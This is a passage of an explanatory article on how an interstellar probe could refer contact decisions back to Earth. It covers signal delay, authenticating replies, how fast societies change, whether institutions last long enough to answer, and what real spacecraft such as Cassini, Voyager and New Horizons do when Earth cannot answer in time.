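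A telescope on this line serves only one target, the star directly behind the Sun, and it must stay precisely aligned. Kerby and Wright (2021), in *Stellar Gravitational Lens Engineering for Interstellar Communication and Artifact SETI*, estimate that it must hold its position to within about 100 metres. Gertz and Marcy doubt that this is practical, because the planets pull the Sun around by about a million kilometres over several years and the telescope would have to follow. Kerby and Wright calculate that modern propulsion could keep the telescope aligned for about a century. That is long enough for an exchange with a probe at a nearby star, but an exchange with a probe 100 light-years away would take 200 years, so Earth would have to replace the telescope.

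Power is another problem. At 650 times Earth's distance from the Sun, sunlight provides about three thousandths of a watt per square metre, according to *Ultra-High-Resolution Astronomy with the Solar Gravitational Lens* (2026), which is too little to run a station. *Propulsion Trades for a 2035-2040 Solar Gravitational Lens Mission* (2026) compares ways to reach the region with a spacecraft that would use nuclear power on arrival and photograph a planet of another star.

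Neither method carries a signal faster than light. Each relay adds a small delay while it detects and resends the message. A signal received through the Sun's lens must travel out past the Sun to the telescope and then back to Earth, which adds at least six days. Both methods can still shorten the total wait when sending the data takes up most of it.

### Checking that a reply is genuine

A probe that has waited for centuries needs a way to check that an instruction came from people on Earth with the authority to send it. Aliens who had studied the probe's transmissions might forge an instruction, and so might other people on Earth.

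One protection is a secret key, a long random number that both Earth and the probe hold. Earth uses it to calculate a short tag for each message, and the probe repeats the calculation to check the tag. As *Authentication of Quantum Messages* explains, a matching tag guarantees that nobody who controls the line has altered or replaced the message, even if anyone can read it. If each key is used for only one message, the method's security need not depend on a mathematical problem being hard to solve. However, anyone who captured the probe and read the key from its memory could send Earth false reports.

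A digital signature protects better against capture. Earth signs with a private key that never leaves Earth, and the probe carries a public key that can check signatures but not make them. Most signature methods rely on mathematical problems that may become easy to solve in the centuries after launch. El-Hadedy (2026), in *WEPWAWET-CORE*, warns that today's spacecraft may still be flying when quantum computers can break current cryptography. The US National Security Agency expects new national-security systems to use a quantum-resistant signature from January 2027. But *A Feasible Hybrid Quantum-Assisted Digital Signature for Arbitrary Message Length* (2023) cautions that researchers have shown such methods to resist only one quantum attack, Shor's algorithm.

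Hash-based signatures look like the safest choice for a long mission. They don't rely on the mathematical problems that other quantum-resistant methods do, and *QKD Entity Source Authentication* (2023) ranks them as the most secure. The fastest and smallest versions become unsafe if the signer reuses a key, so Earth would have to keep accurate records of which keys it had used throughout the mission.

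Signatures can also be long. The shortest signature in Falcon, another quantum-resistant method, takes 5,328 bits, according to *Assessment of cryptographic approaches for a quantum-resistant Galileo OSNMA* (2023). Earth's transmitter could send that easily. If the probe signed its own reports and sent them from 100 light-years away over Messerschmitt and colleagues' link, each signature would take 80 days to transmit, five times as long as the alarm.

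A valid signature shows that the sender has the right key, but not that the sender still has authority to speak for Earth, which may be unclear if governments have changed several times since launch. Each reply should also identify the question it answers, so that the probe can reject an old instruction that someone has recorded and sent again.

### Could the inhabitants notice?

A laser beam aimed at Earth is hard to see from the side. Gertz and Marcy calculate that a one-metre laser shining at Earth from Mercury's distance would light up a circle only 95 kilometres wide. A probe could therefore avoid most observers by transmitting only when the inhabited planet was outside the beam. The beam would also have to miss the inhabitants' spacecraft, and dust would scatter a little of its light. Radio beams are much wider, and *Technosignature Searches of Interstellar Objects* notes that a transmitter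 so close by can be detected even at very low power.

The inhabitants might also be looking for a probe's signals. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) describes Marcy's 2021 search for signals from an alien probe using the Sun's gravitational lens. Kerby and Wright explain that astronomers can find where to look by picking a star and observing the opposite point in the sky. The inhabitants could run the same search around their own star.

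Anyone who detected the beam could work out where it was pointing, and so where Earth is. Sending a referral could therefore reveal Earth's location before people on Earth had decided whether to reveal it. A probe that stayed silent would avoid that risk, but it could not refer the decision to Earth.

Earth's reply could also give the probe away. By Eubanks and colleagues' figures, the launch laser seen from Proxima b would be about 0.2% as bright as a full Moon, though in infrared light invisible to humans. Widening the beam to reach a probe that had moved would make the light fainter but more likely to fall on the inhabited planet.

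## Would Earth's answer still fit when it arrived?

An instruction from Earth can arrive intact and genuine and still be useless, because the situation it deals with has ended. How likely that is depends on how long the probe waits and how fast things change around it. The *pace of change*, *τ*, is the time in which the situation at the target changes enough to alter the right decision. Dividing the wait by *τ* gives a ratio:

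*r* = (2*d*/*c* + *D*) / *τ*

Earth's answer will probably still fit if *r* is well below one, but if *r* is well above one, it will address a situation that no longer exists. For values in between, we can use a simple model in which changes big enough to alter the decision happen at random, once every *τ* years on average. The chance that none happens during the wait is then *e*<sup>−*r*</sup>, which is 90% when *r* is 0.1, 37% when it is 1, and 5% when it is 3.

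### How fast do worlds and societies change?

Nobody has measured *τ* for a contact decision, so we can only estimate it from rates of change in Earth's past. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) modeled two million years of estimated world output as a series of growth modes, each with its own doubling time. Output doubled about every 224,000 years when people lived by hunting and about every 900 years under farming. It now doubles about every 15 years.

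For the time before humans, Hanson uses the size of the largest animal brains, which doubled roughly every 34 million years. Microbes have no brains, but if that doubling time is wrong for them, it is probably too short, because Earth had microbes for around three billion years before animals became common.

Political change has its own timescale. Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, found that 168 empires from the past five thousand years lasted 298 years on average. The table uses these figures as values of *τ* and assumes that Earth deliberates for ten years.

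| What the answer depends on | Stand-in for *τ* | Ratio at Proxima Centauri | Ratio at 100 light-years | Ratio at 1,000 light-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A world of microbes | 34 million years | 0.0000005 | 0.000006 | 0.00006 |
| A hunting society | 224,000 years | 0.00008 | 0.0009 | 0.009 |
| A farming society | 900 years | 0.02 | 0.23 | 2.2 |
| Which state rules there | 298 years | 0.06 | 0.7 | 6.7 |
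| An industrial society | 15 years | 1.2 | 14 | 134 |

The same planet can appear in several rows because each decision has its own *τ*. For farmers 100 light-years away, an answer about what knowledge to share would probably still fit, while an answer that named the kingdom to speak to would have about an even chance of fitting. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) connects this kind of data with the writer Stewart Brand's idea that a society has fast and slow layers, and puts the "clock speed" of governance at around 200 years.

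### Microbes at 1,000 light-years

Suppose a probe reached a world of microbes 1,000 light-years away and asked in AD 26 whether it might land and take samples. The question reached Earth in 1026, Earth replied at once, and the answer arrives in 2026. Individual strains of microbe evolve quickly, but 2,000 years is only about 0.00006 of the time over which a whole biosphere changes character. If Earth had debated for another thousand years, the fraction would have risen only to about 0.00009.

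A local accident, such as an eruption at the chosen landing site, could still make Earth's answer out of date by the time it arrived. The probe could too, if it had already released Earth microbes. These might spread within years, and *τ* would shrink from millions of years to almost nothing.

In this case, the larger weakness is Earth's knowledge of biology. Taken literally, the dates mean that the people who received the question in 1026 had never seen a microbe, because microscopes did not yet exist. Their answer would reach a world that had hardly changed, but it would be based on thousand-year-old knowledge. A future Earth would understand biology much better, but its answer would also be a thousand years old when it arrived.

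### A society at 100 light-years

Suppose the probe is 100 light-years away, orbiting a planet whose society follows Earth's history year for year. In 1826, it sends Earth a request for instructions on whether to stay hidden and whether to help the inhabitants get rid of smallpox. At that point, the inhabitants have just opened their first steam railways and have no radio.

The question reaches Earth in 1926. By then the inhabitants have radio and have flown their first liquid-fuelled rocket, but the report describes them as they were in 1826. The answer arrives in 2026, 46 years after the inhabitants declared smallpox eradicated. The probe might be unable to obey an order to stay hidden, because the inhabitants now have telescopes that could find it and spacecraft that might reach it. If they had already found it and were trying to talk to it, they could take its silence as a threat.

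The probe could not have predicted this from the growth it saw. In one version of Hanson's model, the growth that dominated from 1730 to 1903 had a doubling time of 58 years. Using that as *τ* gives a ratio of 3.4 for a 200-year wait, while using today's 15 years gives 13. An observer who arrived a few centuries earlier and measured the growth rate of the farming era would have expected a ratio of about 0.2. Because *τ* can shrink during the wait, the probe has to forecast it as well as measure it. Open Philanthropy notes in an essay on long-run growth that the world economy doubled between 2000 and 2019, a pace unthinkable in the Middle Ages.

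Hanson thinks the pace of economic growth could jump again. If the next growth mode were faster than the present one by as much as earlier modes were faster than their predecessors, output would double about every two weeks. It would then double more than 200 times between a probe at Proxima Centauri sending a question and receiving even an immediate answer.

If the probe keeps reporting while Earth deliberates, the decision-makers can revise their answer until they send it. Their newest information is then *d*/*c* old, and the answer takes another *d*/*c* to arrive, so they have to forecast how the situation changes over 2*d*/*c*. Longer deliberation still delays the answer, but it doesn't make the evidence behind it any older on arrival.

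That forecast would rest on little evidence, because Earth's history is the only example available. The decision-makers of 1926 might have guessed from it that a society with steam railways would soon have radio, but farming societies went thousands of years without industrialising. If the forecast were wrong, a reply that stated a principle, such as leaving if the inhabitants ask the probe to, would be more likely to still apply than one that ordered a specific action.

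### Would the society be older and slower?

An industrialising society is close to the worst case for referral, but a probe might seldom meet one. Kipping, Frank and Scharf (2020) argue in *Contact Inequality* that a first contact will probably be with a society older than ours. They assume that every detectable society has the same chance of ending in any given year, so most are short-lived. But a society that lasts ten times as long is ten times as likely to exist when somebody looks. They compare this to an old forest, where trees over 1,000 years old might be 1% of all trees that ever grow but 10% of those standing on any one day.

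Nobody knows the average lifetime, so the model assigns probabilities to a range of possible averages up to some maximum. If that maximum is more than about 2.7 times humanity's present age as a detectable society, a society we detect is more likely to be older than ours than younger. Kipping and colleagues also try a cautious setting where half of all such societies are younger than ours and half are older. In that case, their formulas give a 74% chance that a detected society is older than ours, and its average age is 4.7 times ours. If we count our age from the start of radio about a century ago, that average is only about 470 years. If the maximum is far larger, the likely age is thousands or millions of years.

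The result depends on longer-lived societies being more likely to be detected. Kipping and colleagues acknowledge that it would reverse if societies became so much harder to detect with age that long-lived ones were less likely to be detected overall, but they doubt that this is usually the case. A society that hid completely would count as extinct in their model, so it would not affect the result.

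They count only societies whose technology astronomers could detect, whereas a probe could also find people with no such technology. The reasoning about lifetimes still applies, because slow phases of history last longer, so a visitor is more likely to arrive during one. On Hanson's dates, a visitor who reached Earth at a random moment in the past two million years would have found hunters more than 99% of the time. The chance of arriving in the last 200 years would have been one in 10,000. But humans would not choose targets at random. If they aimed probes at planets with signs of industry, they would be selecting societies in fast phases.

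The model covers only a society's age, and an older society may not change more slowly. One argument that it would is that fast growth cannot last. An economy that doubled every 15 years for a thousand years would grow by a factor of about 100 billion billion. Similarly, Kipping and colleagues think a long-lived society could not sustain pollution and climate change. But growth on Earth has sped up over the long run, and a society 470 years into its radio age might still be growing faster and faster.

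Even an old society whose economy and institutions hardly changed could act quickly. It might decide within a day whether to welcome the probe, question it or destroy it. Greater age therefore makes Earth's answer more likely to still fit when the question is about long-term policy, such as whether to share a technology, but it helps little when the probe has to answer a demand.

### What changes between launch and arrival

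The journey usually takes longer than the exchange of messages. Smith (2022) asks in *On the first probe to transit between two interstellar civilizations* which probe from a steadily improving programme would reach another star first. The earliest probes are slow, so later ones overtake them. According to Centauri Dreams' *The Order of Interstellar Arrival* (2023), the idea builds on Andrew Kennedy's 2006 work on the "incentive trap of progress", the temptation to keep postponing a launch because a later probe would be faster.

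In Smith's simpler model, the first probe leaves at speed *v*<sub>0</sub> and would take a time *T*<sub>0</sub> to arrive. Every *T* years, engineers add another *v*<sub>0</sub> to the speed of new probes. A probe launched at time *t* therefore arrives at

*t* + *T*<sub>0</sub>*T* / (*t* + *T*).

Launching later shortens the flight but also delays its start. The earliest arrival comes from a launch at √(*T*<sub>0</sub>*T*) − *T*.

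Smith takes Voyager 2, which would take 80,000 years to reach one of the nearest stars, as the first probe launched, and sets *T* at 100 years. The first probe to arrive is then one launched about 2,730 years into the programme. It flies for 2,830 years and reaches the star some 74,000 years before Voyager 2 would. By then, Earth is launching probes that travel twice as fast as the one that has just arrived. Smith also tries exponential improvement, which makes the new probes 2.7 times as fast.

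Smith calls these models back-of-the-envelope, and the 100-year figure is only loosely based on the history of rockets. They still show how old a probe's starting assumptions could be. In one exponential example, the target is 101 light-years away and the first probe to arrive takes 200 years. If that probe reached the society that follows Earth's history in 1826, it would have left Earth in 1626, when its designers saw the target planet as it was in about 1526 because of the light delay. They would have prepared the probe for a world without steam engines, but Earth's answer would reach it in the age of spaceflight.

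An answer from Earth always rests on fresher evidence than the knowledge loaded into the probe at launch, which favours asking Earth. That knowledge is *d*/*c* + *d*/*v* old when a probe travelling at speed *v* arrives. The observations behind Earth's answer are 2*d*/*c* old when the answer arrives, which is always less because *v* is less than *c*. In Smith's example at the nearest star, Earth's observations would be about eight years old and the probe's knowledge more than 2,800. Even an answer too out of date to follow in full could therefore improve on what the probe brought with it.

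Earth's technology would also have advanced since the probe was launched, so the people answering might ask it to do things it was never equipped for, or prefer to send a better one. In the nearest-star example, a replacement launched when the question reached Earth would take about 1,400 years to reach the star, so a radio reply would still get there far sooner.

### Would the authority still exist?

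Earth's institutions may not last through the exchange. Ciliberti found that the lifetimes of empires fit an exponential curve, which means an empire's chance of ending in the next year does not depend on its age. With an average lifetime of 298 years, that chance is about 0.34%, and the probability of surviving *t* years is *e*<sup>−*t*/298</sup>. Samuel Arbesman's earlier analysis of about 40 ancient empires gave an average closer to 220 years. The table applies both averages to an authority that a probe consults.

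| Average lifetime | Chance of ending each year | Still exists after 200 years | Still exists after 2,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 298 years | 0.34% | 51% | 0.12%, or 1 in 820 |
| 220 years | 0.45% | 40% | 0.01%, or 1 in 8,900 |

These figures count from when the probe sends its question. If the designers named the authority at launch, it must also last through the probe's outward journey. For a probe travelling at a fifth of the speed of light, a question from Proxima Centauri would reach Earth about 25 years after launch. Based on the 298-year average, the authority would have a 92% chance of still existing then. From 100 light-years away, the question would arrive 600 years after launch, and the chance falls to 13%.

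Assuming a constant risk is a simplification. Marten Scheffer and colleagues studied 324 premodern states in *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023) and found that a state's risk of ending rose over its first two centuries and then levelled off. If that pattern held, a new authority would at first be less likely to end than one already 200 years old. *Cliophysics* describes a U-shaped risk in some countries, high for new political systems, lower for established ones and high again later.

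The estimates for 2,000 years are especially weak because so few states have lasted that long. Ciliberti's data include only two, Elam in ancient Iran and the Pandyan dynasty in southern India. They make up about 1% of the sample, ten times what the exponential curve predicts. But how long they lasted depends on how researchers define and date a state. Kemp (2024), in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, left Elam out of a similar collection, which excluded cases with unclear statehood or badly dated beginnings and ends.

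An "end" in these data can also be a modest event. Kemp counts Rome's change from republic to empire as an end, along with changes of dynasty in China. In the BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025), Kemp explains that some endings only replace the ruling elite, while others destroy government and writing. A probe could still get an answer after a coup, perhaps from the same offices and transmitter. The chance of a reply is therefore higher than the survival figures suggest.

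Premodern states are an uncertain guide to the future. Scheffer argues in Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) that unfairness and scarcity can still destabilise societies. An international body might last longer than its member states or collapse sooner, and the United Nations, founded in 1945, is too young to show which. A few institutions, including the papacy and the University of Bologna, are much older, but we can learn little about a new institution's odds by looking only at survivors.

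A long exchange would depend on a civilisation outlasting its governments, as civilisations usually do. *The Fermi Paradox revisited* (2022) calculates that a civilisation would need to last more than about 3,000 years from its first use of radio to receive a reply from a neighbouring one, which is about ten times as long as the average empire lasts. A probe at a similar distance would almost certainly get its reply from a successor to the authority that sent it.

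### How long should Earth deliberate?

Deliberating longer could produce a better answer, but it makes the answer less likely to fit when it arrives, by an amount that depends on *τ*. With an industrial society at Proxima Centauri, the chance that nothing decisive changes during the wait is 57% if Earth replies at once and 29% if it deliberates for ten years. With microbes, Earth could deliberate for centuries and its answer would be almost as likely to fit, provided that the probe lasted and that waiting did not itself destroy options.

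Long deliberation also makes it more likely that the deciding authority will end before it reaches a decision. Ciliberti's average implies a 3% chance of this during a ten-year process and a 29% chance during a century-long one. A successor might then start again, and the 2026 SETI declaration sets no deadline that would limit how often this happened.

Earth could avoid some delay by matching the procedure to the question. An alarm about a fast-changing society would go to a small body with a deadline, and a report of microbes would go to a slow, broad consultation. The small body would have to exist before the alarm came, because setting it up afterwards would use up the time it was meant to save.

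### Who counts as humanity?

If a probe's instructions require it to ask humanity, the answer could arrive centuries later from people with different beliefs. According to Foresight Institute's *Value Drift & Paretotropism*, it is commonly accepted that people's descendants will have different values. Basic needs such as food and shelter stay the same, but laws and stated purposes change.

In 1826 slavery was still legal in the British Empire and much of the United States. If a probe sent by the governments of that year asked Earth today how to treat an alien society, most people now would trust a modern answer more than one from 1826. The senders, however, might have thought their descendants had betrayed them. People today could feel the same about their own descendants, and they cannot check whether a future change of values will be an improvement.

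One response is for the probe to judge a successor more by how it came to power than by whether it shares the senders' values. Laws and treaties normally stay in force when the government that made them falls, until someone with the authority changes them. By the same rule, a probe could accept an answer from a body that had taken over the role by agreed steps, even if the senders would have disliked the answer, and reject one from a group that had seized the transmitter.

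Hanson makes a more general version of this argument in *Prefer law to values*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. He compares living alongside robots far more capable than people to choosing a country to retire to. A retiree can live among neighbours with different tastes as long as both sides accept a law that keeps disputes from ending in theft or violence. By the same reasoning, people launching a probe could let their successors want different things, as long as an accepted procedure still bound those successors.

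The analogy is weakest on how the aliens would be treated, which matters most for contact. Hanson's law protects people who live under it and can trade with one another, while the aliens would have no part in Earth's procedure. A successor could follow every agreed step and still order the probe to exploit them. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a reply to Hanson, accepts that differences in what people want for themselves matter little, but holds that an agent that wanted others to do well would be far better than one that only traded with them. How a successor treats aliens depends on whether it wants others to do well. The senders could give the aliens some protection by writing limits into the procedure, such as a ban on force, but a successor with the power to change the procedure could remove those limits.

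Procedure may depend on shared values in another way. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* points out that law protects the weak only while most of those with power stay committed to it. That commitment might survive large changes in people's beliefs if it comes from how institutions work. But if it comes from human traits such as empathy or conformity, a successor without those traits might follow the procedure and ignore its purpose. A probe light-years away could check the signature and the recorded chain of succession, but it could hardly tell whether the successor that replied still respected that purpose.

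The sender can also lose its authority while its answer is in transit. An answer from Earth takes a century to reach a probe 100 light-years away, and on Ciliberti's average there is a 29% chance that the sender will no longer exist when it arrives. At 1,000 light-years the chance is 97%. A successor that disagreed could send a cancellation, but it would travel no faster than the original order. If it left 50 years after the order, it would reach a stationary probe 50 years after the order did, and the probe could already have carried the order out.

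## What do spacecraft do today when Earth cannot answer in time?

Spacecraft in the outer solar system already face problems that develop faster than Earth can respond. Morgan's *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft* gives an example from Cassini, the NASA probe that orbited Saturn from 2004 to 2017. If a valve in its fuel system had failed to close, tank pressure could have become catastrophic before the first abnormal reading reached Earth, because signals from Saturn take more than an hour to arrive.

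NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which built Cassini, divides fault handling between the spacecraft and people on Earth. Morgan explains that a craft should generally handle a fault itself only when people on Earth could not do so in time or when it would be impractical for them to try. Even then, people on Earth are still responsible for finding the cause and returning the craft to normal work.

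### Safe mode

A spacecraft normally follows a command sequence, a stored list of instructions with a time for each. While the sequence runs, software compares measurements such as temperature and voltage with limits that engineers have set. Many of these checks trigger a response only if a reading stays outside its limit for some time, so a brief glitch does not interrupt the mission. New Horizons, the Pluto probe, has about 170 rules for handling faults (Hersman, Rogers and colleagues, 2023, *The New Horizons Spacecraft*).

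Morgan describes what Cassini would do if one of its three nuclear power units short-circuited:

1. The power system detects that the voltage has stayed too low. It isolates all three units and cuts power to everything the craft can do without.
2. Once the voltage recovers, the power system switches essential equipment back on, including the main computer.
3. The computer checks the three units and reconnects the ones that work.
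4. The computer starts safe mode. It ends the command sequence, switches off the science instruments, and turns the craft so that no part gets too hot or too cold.
5. The craft changes to an antenna with a wide beam and to low data rates, and waits for commands.

A wide beam can reach Earth even if the craft points slightly the wrong way, but it carries data slowly. In safe mode, New Horizons spins about five times a minute to stay steady and keeps its antenna pointed at Earth. If it no longer has valid data on Earth's position, it can find the Sun with a simple sensor and point its antenna there, as Rogers and Flanigan explain in *New Horizons Encounter Rehearsal Planning and Execution*. This works because Earth always appears close to the Sun from so far away.

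Safe mode gives engineers time to respond to a fault, and they often need much longer than the signals take to travel. When a single bit flipped in one of Voyager 2's computers in 2010, engineers took about two weeks to get readable engineering data back and another two to get scientific data, according to Matsumoto's *Voyager Interstellar Mission* (2016). Correcting the craft's timing took a further four and a half months. Matsumoto adds that faults tend to happen when nobody is monitoring the craft, and that new data may have overwritten some of the evidence by the time anyone looks.

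### When Earth goes silent

Safe mode is of little use if the craft can't receive commands from Earth, so spacecraft also carry a command-loss timer that restarts whenever a command arrives. If the timer runs out, the software treats the silence as an onboard fault and tries to restore contact.

The timer on each of the two Voyagers runs for six weeks. Matsumoto says the team tries to send a reset command every week, so several can fail to arrive before the craft reacts. *Voyager Approach to Maintaining Science Data Acquisition*, a project document from the 1990s, describes what happens if none gets through.

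| Time since the last command | What the craft does |
|---|---|
| 6 weeks | Tries different combinations of its receiving equipment |
| 8 weeks, or later if a temporary command sequence is still running | Cancels manoeuvres that may need updated figures from Earth |
| About 30 weeks, after four failed attempts to restore contact | Powers down the platform that held its cameras, and continues with a reduced scientific programme for as long as it works |

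Engineers first wrote this fallback programme for Voyager 2 after one of its two receivers failed in 1978. By 2016, neither Voyager 1 nor Voyager 2 had needed it. The programme relies on information stored in advance, including directions for keeping the antenna pointed at Earth. The directions loaded in 1989 lasted until 2020 on Voyager 1 and 2017 on Voyager 2.

After a set time without a command, usually several days, Cassini was designed to try one arrangement of radios and antennas after another, pausing for several hours each time so that Earth could send a command. It would have repeated this cycle until a command arrived, whereas Voyager eventually stops looking for a working receiver and carries on with its mission, transmitting data whether or not anyone receives it.

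Both designs treat silence as a sign of a probable fault on the craft. That is sensible for a mission lasting decades, but over centuries the authority that sent the probe may also have disappeared. A probe that heard from Earth only when it asked a question would need a timer longer than 2*d*/*c* + *D*. If Earth sent a message every week without being asked, a probe at Proxima Centauri could use Voyager's six-week timer, because the timer measures the gap between messages, not their travel time. But if something on Earth stopped the messages, it would have happened more than four years before the probe noticed.

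Engineers can prepare a spacecraft for a period when they expect to be unable to send it commands. In 2025, Voyager 1's engineers revived thrusters they had considered unusable for decades. JPL's *NASA's Voyager 1 Revives Backup Thrusters Before Command Pause* (2025) explains that they wanted to finish before the antenna that sends commands to the craft went offline for upgrades.

### New Horizons, ten days before Pluto

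New Horizons was a fly-by probe, so it had only one chance to observe Pluto up close. On 4 July 2015, ten days before its closest approach, it stopped working normally. Signals between the probe and Earth took about four and a half hours each way.

The main computer had been compressing stored data while saving the command sequence for the flyby. The two tasks together overloaded it, so the craft switched to its backup computer and entered safe mode. NASA blamed a timing flaw in the commands and found that no hardware or software had failed.

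The table gives the main events in US Eastern time. Most of the times come from *New Horizons Mission Operations and Encounter Planning* (Bowman, 2023), written by the mission's operations manager. The midday time for the 5 July confirmation comes from *How NASA's Mission to Pluto Was Nearly Lost*, an extract in Nautilus from a book co-written by the mission's leader, Alan Stern.

| Time | Event |
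|---|---|
| 4 July, 1:54 pm | Earth loses the signal |
| 4 July, 3:11 pm | The signal returns, and engineers find the craft in safe mode |
| 4 July, 4 pm | A review board meets |
| 4 July, about 10:30 pm | The team presents a recovery plan, and managers approve it |
| 5 July, 3:40 am | The first recovery commands leave Earth |
| 5 July, about midday | Engineers confirm that normal communication has resumed |
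| 6 July, 2:43 am | The main computer is back in control |
| 6 July, about 9:30 am | Engineers confirm the last recovery steps |
| 7 July | The nine-day flyby sequence starts on schedule |

The team planned the recovery around the signal delay, calculating that four round trips would fit before the flyby sequence was due to start. It used three and kept the fourth in reserve. To save time, Stern told the team not to try to rescue the observations planned for those days. According to *New Horizons "back in action" after safe mode event* (Lakdawalla, 2015), the mission lost 30 of the 496 observations planned from 4 July to the end of the encounter. None was essential, and later observations made up for all but a final search for small moons, which would have been several times as sensitive as the previous one.

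Based on Bowman's times, three signal round trips took up about 26 hours of the recovery, and work on Earth took about 16. If each round trip had taken 18 hours instead of nine, engineers would not have confirmed the last steps until after the flyby sequence was due to start. Nautilus describes an even tighter recovery, which ended on 7 July with four hours to spare.

At Voyager 1's present distance, where a signal's round trip takes two days, New Horizons would have lost nearly four days of the nine-day sequence to the same steps and been ready only about three days before closest approach. If Pluto had been more than about five light-days away, a tiny fraction of the distance to Proxima Centauri, even the first command would have arrived after the craft had flown past.

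### Carrying on through a fault

Safe mode would be disastrous at some moments. Cassini had to fire its engine to slow down and enter orbit around Saturn. If it had entered safe mode and waited for instructions from Earth, it would have flown past the planet. A craft landing on Mars cannot pause its descent either.

Morgan gives the opposite rule for these critical events. The craft must finish the event on time, and its own safety has lower priority until it has done so. If the response to a fault would not interfere with the command sequence, both can run at once. If it would interfere, the craft cancels an ordinary sequence and does not restart it without Earth, but it only pauses a critical one, deals with the fault, and continues.

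New Horizons used the same approach at Pluto. From 7 July it was in "encounter mode", which barred it from entering safe mode until the encounter ended or a time limit ran out. If a computer failed, the craft would take about seven minutes to restart and rejoin the sequence at the right point. Engineers planned each of the most important observations at least twice, more than seven minutes apart, so that one restart could not ruin both. Before the closest pass, the craft also sent home a sample of its best data in case it did not survive.

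The date of the switch to encounter mode also depended on signal delay. Bowman's team thought it would need about four days to recover from an unfamiliar fault. Most of the essential observations began three days before closest approach, so the team started the sequence seven days before it.

The team spent years preparing the spacecraft to carry on safely. They began writing the flyby commands in 2008, built 20 versions of the main sequence, and rehearsed parts of it on the spacecraft in 2012 and 2013. They also prepared a second sequence, in which the craft would use its main antenna as a shield, in case there was dust near Pluto. People on Earth chose between the two less than two weeks before the flyby, after studying the last pictures taken to look for hazards, and the craft had no authority to change that choice.

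New Horizons could follow commands written in advance because Pluto's movements are predictable. The probe arrived 88 seconds early and 45 kilometres from its target point, close enough for the planned observations to work. Engineers could not write a minute-by-minute sequence for a meeting with aliens whose actions they could not predict.

### How much do Mars rovers decide?

Rovers have more freedom than New Horizons did, because they must cross ground that nobody has seen up close. Hein and Baxter note that rovers can identify scientifically interesting rocks and decide to analyse them. Rovers can also choose a path around obstacles. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* describes software that shows engineers why the Perseverance rover took one path instead of another.

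On 8 and 10 December 2025, the Perseverance rover made the first AI-planned drives on another planet. Claude, a model made by Anthropic, planned the drives on Earth. It analyzed images taken from orbit and chose waypoints, which *Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) defines as fixed places where the rover takes up new instructions. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* says that Claude also wrote the commands.

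Before sending those commands, engineers tested them on a virtual copy of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables, according to Particle.news' *NASA Publishes Details After Perseverance Completes First AI-Planned Drives on Mars*. The rover then drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second.

Claude therefore did work that human planners normally do on Earth, and people could still reject its plan. On Mars, the rover chose how to follow the route without waiting for Earth. The second drive lasted two and a half hours. When Mars is farthest from Earth, that is only enough time for three questions and answers, so a rover that had to wait for instructions at every obstacle would hardly move.

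The drives show that an AI can do skilled planning for a spacecraft, but they don't test whether it could do so safely without human checks. Engineers can use a simulation to check whether a route might damage the rover or leave it stuck, but nobody has a simulation of an alien society for checking decisions about contact.

### Where stopping is safe

Stopping works when a craft's surroundings will keep it safe until Earth replies. A probe coasting through empty space can wait for weeks, and so can a rover on firm ground if it has enough power and warmth, but a craft that is landing or entering orbit cannot wait. Designers therefore need to know whether a probe that stops to ask Earth a question will still be safe and able to act when the answer arrives.

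Today's spacecraft never have to consider how anyone nearby will react. New Horizons interrupted its planned work for almost three days, and nothing at Pluto reacted. But the inhabitants of another world might approach a stopped craft or interpret its silence as an answer, so a probe would need separate rules for waiting near them.

Morgan explains that fault systems also do not usually have to protect a craft against sabotage. To keep a craft's behaviour predictable, designers assume that faults happen one at a time, and that the craft will finish dealing with one before the next begins. Inhabitants who wanted to disable a probe could cause a second fault before it had dealt with the first.

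## What could a probe safely do while it waits?

While a probe waits for Earth to decide about contact, it has to avoid making that decision by accident. Safe mode protects a spacecraft from its own faults, but doesn't stop it from harming a nearby planet. A *holding action* is something a probe does, or refrains from doing, to keep later choices open while it waits.

A good holding action is reversible, unobtrusive and sustainable. It is reversible if the probe can later do something else and the action leaves the target much as it would have been otherwise. It is unobtrusive if the inhabitants are unlikely to notice the probe, since noticing it would begin contact whether or not Earth would have chosen that. It is sustainable if the probe can keep it up for the whole wait of 2*d*/*c* + *D*. Microbes cannot notice a probe, so at a world without larger life the action only needs to be reversible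 and sustainable.

The table applies these tests to ten candidate actions. The entries are judgements based on physics and spacecraft practice, because nobody has tried any of these actions at another star.

| Holding action | Can the probe undo it? | Would the inhabitants notice? | Can the probe keep it up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking and parking far out | Only if it has fuel to leave | Perhaps the braking, probably not the parked probe | Until its parts or power fail |
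| Passive observation | Yes | Unlikely from far away | Until its instruments fail |
| Radio silence toward the target | Yes | Only if they have already found the probe | Yes |
| Not landing | Yes | No | Yes, if its orbit is stable |
| Not mining | Yes | No | Until it needs materials for repairs |
| Not replicating | Yes | No | Until the probe itself fails |
| Reporting home | No | Unlikely with a narrow laser beam | While it has power |
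| Keeping fuel to leave | Yes | No | Depends on how well the fuel stores |
| Hibernation | Yes, if it wakes up | Less likely than when it is active | Longer than full activity |
| Departure | Rarely | Perhaps the engine | Yes, but it can no longer watch |

Reporting home fails the test of reversibility because a signal can't be called back, but a probe can't refer a decision without it. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford, in *Further Thoughts on 'Lurkers'*, imagines alien probes near Earth that might report any attempt at contact and do nothing else. He points out that our routine radio signals are only a little over a century old, so such a probe might still be waiting for instructions. It would still be waiting today if its makers were more than about 60 light-years away.

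### Braking and parking

A probe has to brake before it can wait, and braking is hard to hide. A 1,000-tonne probe arriving at a tenth of the speed of light must lose about 450 billion billion joules, roughly three-quarters of the energy humanity uses in a year. How much would be visible depends on the method of braking. Braking steadily over ten years instead of one would cut the average power to a tenth. The probe would also have to start half a light-year out, so most of the braking would happen much farther from the inhabitants.

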